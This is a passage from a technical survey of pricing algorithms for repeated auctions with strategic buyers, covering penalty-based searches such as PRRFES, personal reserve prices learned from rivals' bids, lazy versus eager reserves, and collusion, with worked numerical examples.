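The Monotone algorithm in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* starts at a price of 1. The seller multiplies the price by a factor β slightly below 1 after each refusal and leaves it unchanged after each sale. Amin and colleagues prove that the buyer's best plan is to refuse for a while and then accept in every remaining round.

Suppose the price has reached p. Refusing once more gives up v − p today and saves (1 − β)p in every later round. Over a long horizon this saving is worth γ(1 − β)T_γ·p, so the buyer starts accepting when

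p ≤ v / (1 + γ(1 − β)T_γ).

Smaller cuts bring the final price closer to v but take more rounds. Amin and colleagues balance the two losses by setting β = √T/(1 + √T), which for 10,000 rounds means cuts of about 1 percent.

Suppose a buyer has value 0.80 and γ = 0.9, so T_γ is 10. An honest buyer would refuse 23 times and then pay 0.795. A strategic buyer refuses 32 times and then pays 0.727, so the seller loses about 750 of a possible 8,000 in revenue. With each further refusal, the buyer would give up at least 0.07 to save less than 0.01 in each later round.

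In general, strategic regret is at most √T·(4v·T_γ + 2v·log(1/v)) + v, which is of order T_γ√T. If T_γ is as large as √T, this bound is of order T and no longer guarantees that regret grows more slowly than T. The seller has to know T to choose β, but doesn't need to know γ. Mohri and Muñoz Medina show that a seller who does know γ can improve the bound to order √(T_γ·T) + √T by setting β = 1 − 1/√(T·T_γ). In the example, this reduces the loss from 750 to about 300.

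No decreasing sequence of prices can guarantee regret of lower order than √T, even if the buyer is honest. Suppose v is uniformly distributed between 1/2 and 1, and the seller lowers the price from 1 to 1/2 in k equal steps, stopping at the first sale. On average the buyer refuses about k/2 offers, and each refusal costs the seller at least 1/2. The accepted price is on average 1/(4k) below v, which costs the seller about T/(4k) over T rounds. The sum k/4 + T/(4k) is smallest at k = √T, where it equals √T/2. Uneven steps don't help. Mohri and Muñoz Medina prove that for any decreasing sequence of prices there is an honest buyer against whom regret is at least ¼·√(T − √T).

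### Repeating a refused price

To beat √T, the seller must be able to raise the price after a sale. Mohri and Muñoz Medina start from a fast search that Kleinberg and Leighton designed in 2003 for honest buyers. The seller raises the price in steps of 1/2 until the buyer refuses, goes back to the last accepted price, and continues in steps of 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/256, squaring the step after each refusal. A buyer with a value of 0.80 accepts 0.5 and refuses 1, accepts 0.75 and refuses 1 again, then refuses 0.8125. With steps of 1/256, the buyer accepts twelve increases and refuses 0.8008. After four refusals the seller knows the value to within 1/256.

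An honest buyer rejects a price only once per phase, and a million rounds need at most six phases. Regret over T rounds is of order log log T, and Kleinberg and Leighton proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

A strategic buyer could easily exploit this search, since refusing 0.5 at the start keeps every later price at or below 0.5. Mohri and Muñoz Medina penalize refusals by having the seller repeat a refused price until the buyer has refused it r times in all. The buyer must therefore go without the item for r rounds before seeing a lower price.

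Drutsa (2017), in *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions*, gives a simple version of the argument for why this works. Let δ be the largest price cut that a refusal could ever bring. Accepting p is worth at least v − p. Refusing is worth at most v − p + δ in every round from r rounds later onward, or γ^r·(v − p + δ)/(1 − γ) in total. The buyer therefore lies only if

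v − p < δ·γ^r / (1 − γ − γ^r),

provided that r is large enough to make the denominator positive.

Suppose γ is 0.75 and the first price is 0.5, so δ is 0.5 if the price could fall to zero. A buyer with value 0.9 earns 0.4 by accepting. The table compares that 0.4 with the most the buyer could earn by refusing, and shows which other buyers might lie.

| Refusals required (r) | Most that refusing could be worth at value 0.9 | Values above 0.5 at which a buyer might lie |
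|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | all |
| 5 | 0.85 | all |
| 7 | 0.48 | all |
| 8 | 0.36 | up to 0.83 |
| 9 | 0.27 | up to 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.11 | up to 0.57 |

At r = 8, the buyer with value 0.9 accepts, but one with value 0.8 might still refuse. The range of values at which a buyer might falsely refuse is proportional to the price cut that refusing could bring, so it shrinks as the search proceeds. If the seller has already sold at 0.75, will never go below that price, and now asks 0.8125, only buyers with values below about 0.854 could gain from a false refusal.

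Penalties must be much longer for more patient buyers. Drutsa's formulas give the following lengths for the shortest penalty that gives any bound, and for the penalty that ensures buyers lie only when their values are within δ of the price.

| γ | Shortest useful r | r that confines lies to within δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 22 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 72 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 528 |
| 0.9993 | 10,496 | 11,496 |

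The last row shows the advertiser described earlier, who takes part in 1,000 auctions a day. After every refusal, honest or not, the seller would have to give up sales to this advertiser for more than ten days.

Mohri and Muñoz Medina need penalties that also grow with T. In their search, the seller never again goes above a price the buyer has refused, so a successful lie reduces the seller's revenue in every remaining round. To keep the total loss small, γ^r must be of order 1/T, which makes r roughly T_γ·log T. Regret is then of order T_γ·log T·log log T. For a fixed γ, this is within a factor of log T of the best possible.

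The seller has to know T and an upper limit on γ. If the limit is too low, the penalty may not deter the buyer. For example, a penalty of eight rounds is enough at γ = 0.75 but not at 0.95. In simulations where the seller did not know γ and set r to log T, the penalized search still had far lower regret than Monotone. But the simulated buyer chose one false value and imitated it throughout, which is less flexible than the optimal play the theorem allows for.

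### Recovering from a successful lie

A seller often doesn't know how many rounds a buyer will stay for. Drutsa asks which pricing rules can work without this information, and classifies them by how they respond to the buyer's answers. A rule is consistent if the seller never offers a price below one the buyer has accepted or above one the buyer has refused. Binary search is the standard example. A weakly consistent rule may also repeat a price several times before moving up or down, as a penalty requires. A right-consistent rule only prevents the seller from going below accepted prices, so the seller may later ask for more than the buyer once refused.

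Consistency makes the effect of a lie permanent, even though it seems sensible when the value is fixed. Suppose the seller uses binary search with eight-round penalties, and γ is 0.75. A buyer with value 0.502 who accepts the first offer of 0.5 will never see a lower price, so accepting earns at most 0.002 per round, or 0.008 in total after discounting. If the buyer refuses 0.5 eight times and then 0.25 eight times, the price drops to 0.125 and can never again exceed 0.25. From the seventeenth round on, the buyer gains at least 0.25 per round, worth 0.010 today. Lying is therefore slightly better for the buyer, and it costs the seller at least 0.002 in every round.

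Drutsa generalizes this example. If some sequence of answers leads a weakly consistent seller to cut the price twice below the opening price, and the rule doesn't depend on T, then regret is linear in T for some buyer. The second cut matters because after a single cut from 0.5 to 0.25, the price could rise back towards 0.5 as the buyer accepts offers. Once the buyer has also forced the price below 0.25, consistency prevents it from ever rising above 0.25. The result holds however the buyer discounts the future. Mohri and Muñoz Medina's search avoids this result only by using T to set the penalty, so as T grows, the buyers who gain from lying have values closer and closer to the opening price.

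Drutsa's solution, introduced in *Horizon-Independent Optimal Pricing in Repeated Auctions with Truthful and Strategic Buyers* (2017), is to let the seller try refused prices again. The algorithm is called PRRFES, for Penalized Reject-Revising Fast Exploiting Search. Each phase has three stages:

1. The seller raises the price in equal steps until the buyer refuses. The steps are 1/2 in the first phase, then 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on.
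2. The seller repeats the refused price until the buyer has refused it r times. If the buyer accepts during this stage, the increases resume.
3. The seller offers the last accepted price for 2 rounds in the first phase, then 4, 16, 256 and so on in later ones, ignoring the buyer's answers. The next phase starts from the same price with smaller steps.

If a buyer with value 0.8 lies by refusing 0.5 at the start, the seller offers the item for free for two rounds, then asks for 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The buyer gains only a temporary discount, so the penalty no longer has to protect revenue for all the remaining rounds, and r can stay the same however long the game lasts.

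When r is long enough to confine lies to within δ of the price, each phase costs the seller at most rv + 4. The refusals cost rv, the accepted increases at most 2, and the third stage at most another 2, because its length grows as fast as the remaining uncertainty shrinks. There are at most log₂ log₂ T + 2 phases, so strategic regret is at most

(rv + 4)(log₂ log₂ T + 2).

The comparison of the three algorithms below assumes a buyer with value 0.8 and γ = 0.9. The Monotone figures are actual losses against an optimal buyer, while the figures for the other two are upper bounds on the loss.

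| Rounds | Monotone | Penalized search, T known | PRRFES, T unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 750 | 366 | 156 |
| 1,000,000 | 7,900 | 648 | 172 |

The order log log T omits the dependence on γ, which enters through r. For the advertiser with 1,000 auctions a day and a value of 0.8, the guaranteed maximum regret is about 7 percent of the available revenue after a million rounds, or almost three years. After 100 days it is about 70 percent, so the guarantee is of little use for a campaign that lasts a season.

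Drutsa also shows that shortening the penalty can weaken the guarantee. At γ = 0.75, five refusals are enough to give a bound, but so many buyers might then lie that the bound for each phase rises from about 9.5 to over 200 for a buyer with value 0.8.

A fixed-length penalty also works when discounting is not exactly geometric, as long as the ratio of each round's weight to the previous round's never rises. If the ratio rises, the penalty can fail. With weights of 1/(t(t + 1)), for example, the buyer becomes more patient over time, and a penalty starting in round t has to last more than t² rounds.

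### A price that never falls

A PRRFES seller goes back to an old price and later asks again for one the buyer refused, which buyers may find odd. Drutsa therefore looked for a weakly consistent rule that works without knowing T. Two price cuts are enough to ruin such a rule, so the remaining option was a price that only rises. In *Weakly Consistent Optimal Pricing Algorithms in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyer*, Drutsa (2018) calls this property "nearly necessary" for low regret among such rules.

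The algorithm prePRRFES follows the same search as PRRFES, but the seller offers the price that PRRFES would treat as already accepted, starting from zero. If the buyer accepts, the seller moves to the next higher price. A buyer who wants to stay at the current price has to refuse it r times. The seller then offers that price for a long block of rounds in which the buyer's answers don't affect later prices, before trying smaller increases.

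Suppose a buyer with value 0.8 and γ = 0.75 faces a price of 0.5, and accepting would raise the price to 1. Accepting earns 0.3 now and nothing afterwards, because the price would never again be below 1. Refusing four times and then buying six times at 0.5 is worth 0.312, so the buyer refuses. The seller learns that 1 is too much, and the price stays at 0.5 until the smaller steps begin. Refusing can never lower the price, so it benefits the buyer only if the next price would be too high or barely acceptable.

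Here the seller depends on the buyer's strategic behaviour. An honest buyer with value 0.8 accepts at 0 and at 0.5, then faces a price of at least 1 in every later round, so the seller earns 0.5 in the whole game. The penalty must also be short enough that a buyer will sit through it to keep the price down, but long enough that a buyer with a much higher value will not. At γ = 0.75, only penalty lengths of r = 3 and r = 4 satisfy both conditions. Drutsa guarantees a suitable r only when γ exceeds about 0.618, and the seller has to know γ fairly precisely to find it. For buyers who meet these conditions, regret is again of order log log T.

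The other algorithms benefit from honest buyers but differ in how they cope with mistakes. If a buyer with value 0.8 needlessly refuses 0.5 throughout the first penalty, Mohri and Muñoz Medina's search will never offer a price above 0.5, though the optimal buyer in their theorem might not have refused. A PRRFES seller recovers from this mistake in the next phase.

### Values that change from round to round

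If the buyer draws a new value each round, a refusal may be an honest response to a low draw, but the fixed-value algorithms wrongly treat it as evidence of the buyer's value in later rounds. Suppose values are uniform on [0,1] and an honest buyer faces Monotone for 10,000 rounds. The price keeps falling because some draws are always below it, and it ends near 0.01. Revenue is under 400, compared with 2,500 from a constant price of 0.5.

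Amin and colleagues' Phased algorithm handles such buyers by testing each price many times. The seller chooses from a finite set of prices and works in phases that double in length, starting at 2 rounds. In a phase of L rounds, the seller first offers each price for about L^α rounds in a fixed order, with α between 0 and 1. For the rest of the phase, the seller posts the price that earned the most in those tests. With two prices and α = 1/2, a phase of 65,536 rounds starts with 256 tests of each price.

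The buyer has no reason to lie after the tests, because the seller ignores those answers. A lie during the tests costs the buyer something immediately, but its reward comes only after all the tests are over. A serious lie is one that costs the buyer at least λ. The future rewards are worth at most T_γ in total when the tests end, and the earlier a lie comes, the more it costs relative to those rewards. The number of serious lies worth telling therefore has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of tests. With λ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, an optimal buyer tells at most 72 serious lies about any one price in a phase, with probability at least 99 percent. Those lies could distort 28 percent of the answers when there are 256 tests, but only 7 percent when a later phase has 1,024.

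A larger α makes the tests longer, which deters lying sooner but uses more rounds on bad prices. Strategic regret against the best price in the set is of order T^α + T_γ^(1/α), up to logarithmic factors. If T_γ is about T^(1/4), then α = 1/2 gives regret of order √T. The seller doesn't have to know T or γ to run the algorithm, although the best α depends on both. The bound worsens quickly when the two best prices earn nearly the same revenue, because small distortions can then reverse their order.

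The proof also requires the probability of a sale to change smoothly with the price, which rules out a fixed value. If a buyer's value is always 0.501, refusing a price of 0.50 costs the buyer only 0.001, so the buyer can lie throughout the tests at almost no cost and make the seller lose the best price on the list. Smoothness ensures that nearby prices earn similar revenue, so a buyer cannot greatly reduce the seller's revenue with a lie that costs the buyer very little.

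Mohri and Munoz (2015), in *Revenue Optimization against Strategic Buyers*, reduce regret for random values and a finite set of prices to order log T + 1/log(1/γ). The second term is close to T_γ for patient buyers, so regret now grows only linearly with T_γ. They reach this bound by replacing the exactly optimizing buyer with a model of strategic behaviour they consider more natural, so this bound and the earlier one assume somewhat different buyers.

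### Several bidders with fixed values

When a bidder has rivals, bidding above the reserve price no longer guarantees a purchase at that price. The penalty argument then fails, because it depends on accepting a price p being worth at least v − p to a bidder who values the item at v. Bidders also can't plan their bids for the whole game in advance, because they don't know what their rivals will do later.

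Drutsa (2019), in *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders*, restores the guarantee by isolating one bidder at a time. In each round, the seller sets an ordinary personal reserve for one bidder and a "barrage" price for all the others. A barrage price is so high that paying it once would cancel any gain a bidder could make in the whole game. If no bidder's γ exceeds 0.75, a barrage price of 4 is enough. The bidder with the ordinary reserve effectively faces a posted price, and the seller runs a separate copy of PRRFES with each bidder in turn.

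During penalty rounds, the seller now sets a price of 1 instead of repeating the refused price. A lone buyer who refuses a price has no reason to accept it a few rounds later, but a bidder with rivals may learn something in between and decide to accept. No bidder with a value below 1 wants to buy at 1, so every refusal leads to a full penalty.

The seller also has to find out who has the highest value. Each copy of the search gives a range for one bidder's value, and the seller drops a bidder when the top of their range falls below the bottom of someone else's. A bidder whose value is d below the highest stays in for at most (24 + 5r)/d rounds of their own. Each of those rounds costs the seller an extra d, so a bidder who is not the highest adds at most 24 + 5r to regret, however close the two values are. For M bidders whose highest value is v, total regret is at most

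M(rv + 4)(log₂ log₂ T + 2) + (24 + 5r)(M − 1).

With r = 8, v = 0.8 and a million rounds, this is about 195 for two bidders and 1,230 for ten. An ordinary second-price auction between bidders with values of 0.80 and 0.79 would lose 10,000 against the same benchmark, because the winner would pay 0.79 every time.

Drutsa's bound holds whatever the bidders believe about one another, even if those beliefs are wrong. It also applies to first-price auctions and other formats in which a lone eligible bidder can accept or reject the reserve price. The bound still requires each bidder's value to be fixed and the seller to know an upper limit on every bidder's γ. Regret grows in proportion to M because the seller gives up competition within each round. If all the bidders have the same value, the seller has to learn it M times. Drutsa leaves open whether a seller who let the bidders compete could avoid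 this growth in regret.

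## Reserve prices learned from several bidders' bids

Barrage prices let the seller learn each bidder's value separately, but they remove competition within each round. In *Incentive-Compatible Learning of Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, the published version of their 2020 paper, Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2021) keep the competition and use the other bidders' bids to estimate what one bidder might pay. Bidders draw new values each round, all from the same distribution F, which the seller doesn't know. They maximize their long-run average utility, so they are too patient for the previous section's penalties to deter them.

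### One reserve for everybody

The most direct way to learn a reserve is to choose the one that would have earned the most on recent bids. The histogram method does this using all bids from the last W rounds, and picks the lowest reserve if several tie. The seller then uses that reserve for every bidder in the next round. According to Kanoria and Nazerzadeh, many methods used in practice build on this one.

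Suppose there are two bidders with values uniform on [0,1]. If both are truthful and the window is long, the reserve settles near 1/2, which is Myerson's reserve. Now suppose that one bidder bids 0.378 whenever their value lies between 0.378 and 0.667, and is otherwise truthful. The seller sees a pile of bids at exactly 0.378 and a gap above it, which leaves only two sensible reserves. A reserve of 0.667 gets a good price from the remaining high bids but leaves the item unsold in 44 percent of rounds. A reserve of 0.378 leaves it unsold in only 14 percent. Both earn about 0.383 per round, and the seller takes the lower one. (The exact tie is at 0.3792. At 0.378 the seller would still very slightly prefer 0.667, so the bidder should round up.)

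| | Both truthful | One bidder shades |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve | 0.500 | 0.379 |
| Seller's revenue | 0.417 | 0.383 |
| Utility of the shading bidder | 0.083 | 0.109 |
| Utility of the truthful bidder | 0.083 | 0.135 |

The shading bidder's utility rises by about 31 percent. The seller would earn 0.333 with no reserve, so one bidder's shading removes about 40 percent of the revenue the reserve added. The truthful rival gains even more than the shading bidder, because both face the lower reserve and the rival also faces lower bids.

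Shading rarely changes who wins. The bidder loses a profitable item only when the rival's value falls between 0.379 and the bidder's own value. These losses reduce the bidder's profit by an average of about 0.004 per round, while the lower reserve increases it by about 0.030.

These long-run averages leave out the bidder's losses before the reserve falls. While the window still holds a mixture of honest and shaded bids, the reserve rises above 0.5 before it drops, because fewer bids now lie just above 0.5 and the seller loses fewer sales by asking for more. A bidder who discounts heavily over the length of a window might not find the wait worthwhile. However, Kanoria and Nazerzadeh chose this strategy for its simplicity and expect that a bidder could find a more profitable one.

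### Why a little shading pays

The incentive to shade also exists when values aren't uniformly distributed. Suppose a bidder shades by at most ε. Shading can make them lose the item only if the reserve or the highest rival bid lies within ε below their value. This happens with probability of order ε, and the lost profit is at most ε, so the expected loss is at most of order ε². If the shading lowers the reserve by an amount proportional to ε, the bidder saves that amount whenever the reserve sets their price. The expected gain is therefore of order ε, which exceeds the expected loss when ε is small enough.

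In the uniform example, to lower the reserve from 1/2 to 1/2 − ε, a bidder must shade their bids for values up to about 1/2 + 1.67ε. The reserve sets this bidder's price in a quarter of rounds, when their value is above 1/2 and the rival's is below, so the gain is about ε/4. For example, bidding 0.484 for values between 0.484 and 0.526 lowers the reserve to 0.484. This gains the bidder about 0.004 per round, or 4.8 percent, and costs about 0.00001.

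Kanoria and Nazerzadeh conclude that the seller's loss is also of order ε, and put it at 0.9 percent or more in this last case. They count the lower prices but omit the extra sales from a lower reserve. The actual loss is about 0.2 percent. In general, when a bidder shades in a narrow band like this, the loss is only of order ε², because the seller could always set the reserve at the top of the band, where all the bids are truthful, and revenue is nearly flat around its peak. Revenue falls seriously only when a bidder shades bids on the scale of the first example.

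Most rules that learn a common reserve from bids give bidders an incentive to shade their bids. If all past bids were 1 percent lower, a sensible rule would set the reserve 1 percent lower. With two bidders, if such a rule treats them alike and responds smoothly to their bids, each can lower the reserve by about half a percent by shading their bids by 1 percent. Pooling all the bids into one distribution and using the best posted price for that distribution as the reserve has the same weakness.

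Bidders have less reason to manipulate the reserve when they face more competition. With n uniform bidders, a reserve of 1/2 sets a given bidder's price with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is 1 in 4 for two bidders but less than 1 in 1,000 for ten. Each bidder also has less influence on the reserve. But the reserve is also less useful to the seller when there are many bidders, so bidders have the most reason to manipulate it in the auctions where it is most useful. Auctions with few bidders are common. *A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices* (Paes Leme, Pál and Vassilvitskii, 2016) cites a dataset of advertising auctions with a median of six bidders.

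Competition can sometimes make truthful bidding nearly optimal even when all bidders face a common reserve. In the 2014 model of Kanoria and Nazerzadeh, each bidder's value stays the same throughout, and the seller doesn't know whether the items are of a high or a low type. The reserve starts low and rises permanently once anyone bids above a set threshold. A bidder who hides a high value can't stop a rival from triggering the increase, so hiding it achieves little. The mechanism is approximately incentive compatible when the two types are different enough, and in their numerical examples it earns up to 23 percent more than the best constant reserve. Yahoo's reserve-price experiment used another partial remedy, leaving the highest bid in each auction out of the estimates.

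### A personal reserve from the others' bids

The main remedy in the 2021 paper is to give each bidder a personal reserve that the bidder's own bids cannot affect. To set bidder i's reserve, the seller pools the bids that everyone else made in the last W rounds and treats them as a sample of values. If F̂ is the distribution of those bids, the reserve is the price r that maximizes

r(1 − F̂(r)).

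With three bidders and a window of 1,000 rounds, the seller learns each reserve from 2,000 bids. The seller then runs a second-price auction in which only the highest bidder can win. If that bidder meets their own reserve, they pay the larger of the reserve and the second-highest bid. If not, the item goes unsold, even if another bidder has met a lower reserve.

To prove dynamic incentive compatibility, we take one bidder and assume that the others will be truthful from now on. In any round, the price this bidder has to beat is the larger of their personal reserve and the highest rival bid. The reserve depends only on rivals' bids, and truthful rivals bid their values whatever happened before. So nothing the bidder does in one round changes the prices they face later. The bidder can treat each round as a separate auction, and Vickrey's argument shows that truthful bidding is best in each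 one.

This reasoning applies after any history and for any current values of the rivals, so the mechanism satisfies the periodic ex post condition. It also holds for any discount factor and any number of rounds, since a plan that is best in each round separately is best however the bidder weights the rounds. The seller doesn't need to know how patient the bidders are, and can publish all past bids and reserves without weakening the result.

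However, a bidder whose value is below their reserve can't profit from winning, so any bid below the reserve is as good as the truth, and Nedelec and colleagues note that such a bidder might as well bid zero. These low bids help set other bidders' prices. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh suggest setting all reserves to zero in a small, randomly chosen fraction of rounds. Bidders know about this but can't tell which rounds are affected, so bidding too low might lose them a bargain. If the fraction is 1 percent, it costs the seller at most 1 percent of Myerson's benchmark.

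### How much the seller earns

When all bidders draw from the same F, the personal reserves all converge to Myerson's reserve as the window grows. The guarantee assumes that the hazard rate of F, f(v)/(1 − F(v)), never falls as v rises, which is true of uniform, exponential and normal distributions. The mechanism then earns at least a fraction 1 − ε of Myerson's benchmark if

W ≥ C·log(1/ε)/ε²,

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on F. To halve the shortfall, the seller needs a little over four times as many rounds. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh suggest that a few thousand impressions should be enough for good results, which a busy exchange sells very quickly.

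The proof starts from the fact that, with W rounds of truthful bids, the estimated distribution is very likely to be within about √(log W/W) of the true one at every price. The chosen reserve r therefore earns nearly as much from a single buyer as the ideal reserve r\* would. The hazard-rate assumption ensures that a buyer accepts r\* with probability at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, which lets the proof bound the loss as a percentage of the ideal reserve's revenue. Without this assumption, the best price might depend on very rare high values that a sample could easily miss.

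The percentage loss from using a reserve of r instead of the ideal r\* is never greater with rivals than with a single buyer. If the highest rival bid is b, the bidder faces a price of max(r, b), where the ideal auction would charge max(r\*, b). Revenue from one buyer rises with the price up to r\* and falls beyond it. If b is below r\*, the price either stays at r or rises from r to b, which is closer to r\*. If b is above both reserves, the two auctions charge the same price. If b is between r\* and a higher r, the ideal auction charges b, which earns less than r\* would, so the loss from charging r is smaller than with a single buyer.

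If the seller uses all past bids instead of a fixed window, the total shortfall over T rounds is at most of order √T·log T. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh prove that, for exponentially distributed values, the shortfall is at least of order T^(1/3), up to an arbitrarily small reduction in the exponent. They do not close the gap between these bounds, but suspect that the true order is close to T^(1/3). When F is regular but its hazard rate sometimes falls, as with log-normal values, the window has to grow with 1/ε³, and the seller must not use the very largest bids as reserves.

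Impressions also differ, since an advertiser may pay more for some users or websites. In an extension of the model, a bidder's value is the sum of a part common to all bidders, which depends on the item's observed features, and a private part. For each bidder, the seller estimates the common part by least squares from the others' bids, adjusts those bids to fit the current item, and computes the reserve as before. The seller then lowers this reserve slightly so that estimation errors don't price the bidder out. Truthfulness follows from the same proof.

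### Overbidding to remove a rival

For a product in unlimited supply, such as software, calculating each buyer's price without using their own bids would be enough to make truthful bidding optimal. But when each round has only one item, bidders can also gain by eliminating rivals. The rule that only the highest bidder can win is meant to prevent this.

Sellers can apply personal reserves in two ways. Under lazy reserves, the seller finds the highest bidder first and then checks that bidder's reserve, as in the mechanism above. Under eager reserves, the seller first removes everyone who has not met their own reserve and then runs a second-price auction among the rest. Paes Leme and colleagues illustrate the difference with three bidders, A, B and C, who bid 7, 5 and 3:

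| Reserves for A, B, C | Lazy | Eager |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 2 | unsold | B wins and pays 3 |
| 2, 6, 1 | A wins and pays 5 | A wins and pays 3 |

Both versions are truthful in a single round if the reserves are fixed in advance. But when the seller learns the reserves from others' bids, bidders can gain by overbidding under eager reserves. In an example with two bidders whose values are again uniform, the first bids truthfully. The second bids 1 whenever their value is above 1/2 and bids truthfully otherwise. Half of the second bidder's bids are now 1, so a price of 1 seems to earn 1/2 per round, twice as much as a price of 1/2. The seller therefore sets the first bidder's reserve at 1, and the first bidder never wins again.

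The second bidder's own reserve stays at 1/2, because it depends only on the first bidder's honest bids. With no rival left, the second bidder wins whenever their value is above 1/2 and pays 1/2. Their utility is 1/8 per round, 50 percent more than the 1/12 from truthful bidding. Exaggerating costs them nothing because their own bids never set the price they pay. Revenue falls from 5/12 to 1/4, and the honest bidder's utility falls to zero. A milder exaggeration, bidding 0.6 for values between 0.5 and 0.6, also gains a bidder about 3 percent.

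Under lazy reserves, the same strategy gives the second bidder a utility of 1/16, less than the 1/12 they would get by bidding truthfully. The honest bidder can no longer win, but the seller still includes their bid when finding the highest and second-highest bids. The second bidder wins with a bid of 1 but has to pay the honest bidder's bid if it is above 1/2, and that is sometimes more than the item is worth to the second bidder.

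This protection disappears if bidders bid zero when they can't meet their reserves. Nedelec and colleagues point out that a lazy auction then works like an eager one, and an overbidder would again face no competition. Occasionally setting reserves to zero therefore also protects bidders from one another, because it gives those with high reserves a reason to keep bidding their values.

For the same bids and reserves, eager reserves always produce at least as much total welfare as lazy ones. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that the best eager reserves also earn at least as much revenue as the best lazy ones when bidders' values are independent, and that neither version can earn more than twice as much as the other. In their simulations on bids from a large advertising exchange, eager reserves earned more even when the seller had not fully optimized them. But these comparisons hold the bids fixed,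 so they leave out any overbidding that eager reserves might encourage.

Lazy reserves are easier to optimize and test than eager ones. The seller can optimize each lazy reserve separately, in time nearly proportional to the number of stored bids. Finding the best eager reserves is NP-hard (no known algorithm is fast on all large cases), because each bidder's reserve affects the revenue from the others. This also makes trials of eager reserves easy to misjudge. With two uniform bidders and no reserve, revenue is 0.333. If the seller tries an eager reserve of 1/2 on only one bidder, revenue drops to 0.292, so the reserve appears to reduce revenue, even though applying it to both bidders would raise revenue to 0.417. The same trial with a lazy reserve would earn 0.375, halfway between the revenue with no reserve and the revenue with a reserve on both bidders.

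*Dynamic Incentive-aware Learning* (2020) studies reserves that depend on an item's features. It uses lazy reserves because the seller can optimize them effectively, and notes that keeping bidders truthful is hard with eager ones. But according to Nedelec and colleagues, sellers generally use eager reserves in practice. An exchange may therefore still reward overbidding even if it computes each bidder's personal reserve from other bidders' data.

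### Entrance fees

Under Myerson's benchmark, bidders keep some profit, which the seller can take by charging for entry. With two uniform bidders and no reserve, each expects to gain 1/6 per round. If the seller charges each of them 1/6 before they learn their value for that round, revenue rises to 2/3. This equals the average of the higher value, and no mechanism could earn more from willing bidders.

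To do this without knowing F, Kanoria and Nazerzadeh begin with N rounds of ordinary second-price auctions. The seller then estimates each bidder's fee from the others' bids in those rounds and subtracts √(2·log N/N) to avoid driving anyone away by mistake. This discount is 0.043 after 10,000 rounds, about a quarter of the ideal fee, and 0.005 after a million.

Bidders might overbid during the first phase to make their rivals' fees unaffordable. To discourage this, the seller replaces any bidder who refuses to pay with one of that bidder's old bids, and the item goes unsold if that bid is the highest. This serves the same purpose as the lazy rule, but less well. If a rival happened to bid unusually low during the first phase, a bidder would rather face those old bids than the rival's new ones. The mechanism is therefore only approximately incentive compatible. With high probability, the possible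 gain is at most of order √(log N/N) per round. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh add that online advertising markets don't currently charge such up-front payments.

### Unlike bidders, lone bidders and colluding bidders

A personal reserve based on other people's bids works well only if those people are similar to the bidder. Suppose A's values are uniform on [0,1] and B's are uniform on [δ, 1 + δ], with δ between 0 and 1. The seller gives A a reserve of (1 + δ)/2, which would suit B, and gives B a reserve of 1/2, which would suit A, so the stronger bidder faces the lower reserve. Some items also go unsold unnecessarily if only the highest bidder can win. With δ = 0.2, the reserves are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, so if A bids 0.58 and B bids 0.55, neither gets the item.

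Truthful bidding remains optimal, since the proof does not require bidders to be alike. The revenue loss is also small when δ is small, because each error is of order δ and its effect on revenue is of order δ². Compared with the best auction for known distributions, the seller loses about 0.8 percent of revenue at δ = 0.1, 2.7 percent at 0.2 and 5.3 percent at 0.3. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh report 0.54, 1.9 and 3.9 percent, but their formula slightly understates what the best auction earns. For n bidders whose value densities never exceed f_max, they prove that the loss per round is at most 2(n − 1)·f_max·δ², where δ is now the largest difference between any two bidders' virtual values.

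This bound does not help when one bidder is much stronger than the rest. If bidder A's values are uniform on [0,1] and bidder B's on [0,10], B's reserve is only 1/2, while A's is 5, which A can never meet. The seller earns about 0.58 per round, but could earn 2.5 by ignoring A and posting a price of 5 to B. New Zealand's spectrum auctions raised so little because some bidders were much stronger than their rivals, and a reserve based on the rivals' low bids would not have helped much.

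With a single bidder, there are no other bids in the auction to learn from. The histogram method doesn't work here, because a lone bidder can push the reserve close to zero, just as a lone buyer can with a standard bandit algorithm. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh point out that the seller can also use earlier bids from people outside the current auction. If only one advertiser wants a particular user, the seller could base the price on what similar advertisers bid for similar users. If no comparable bidders exist, the seller has to return to posted prices and the penalties they require.

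Collusion undermines the scheme more directly, because incentive compatibility here means only that no bidder gains by lying alone. Suppose two bidders with uniformly distributed values agree to bid half their values. Each one's bids then set the other's reserve at 1/4, the same bidder wins as before, and every price halves. Revenue falls from 0.417 to 0.208, while each bidder's utility rises from 0.083 to 0.188.

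Bidders need some way to enforce such an agreement. If one bidder will keep halving their bids whatever happens, the other can't influence the prices they face, so they do best by bidding truthfully and earning 0.240. But bidders who meet constantly can threaten to stop cooperating, which would eventually bring the cheat's earnings back to 0.083. No agreement is necessary when one company bids through two accounts, or when one demand-side platform chooses the bids of several advertisers. To stop the company or platform from lowering its own prices, the seller would have to exclude all the bids it controls, not just those from one account.

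*Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva, Dowling and Aswani, 2025) applies a similar idea to a single auction of several identical items. The seller uses a machine-learning classifier to predict which bidders are colluding, and computes one price for everybody from the other bidders' bids. This price is never below any bid used to compute it, so nobody whose bid influences the price can win. The predicted non-colluders buy first, and the predicted colluders can then buy what is left at the same price. If the predictions are perfect, even the colluding group does best by bidding truthfully.

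When the classifier makes mistakes, honest bidders still have no reason to lie, but colluders it misses can influence the price. Kudva and colleagues find that missing a colluder does less harm than wrongly accusing an honest bidder. They don't analyse repeated auctions in which bidders can change their behaviour to fool the classifier.

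## Bidding to imitate a different distribution of values

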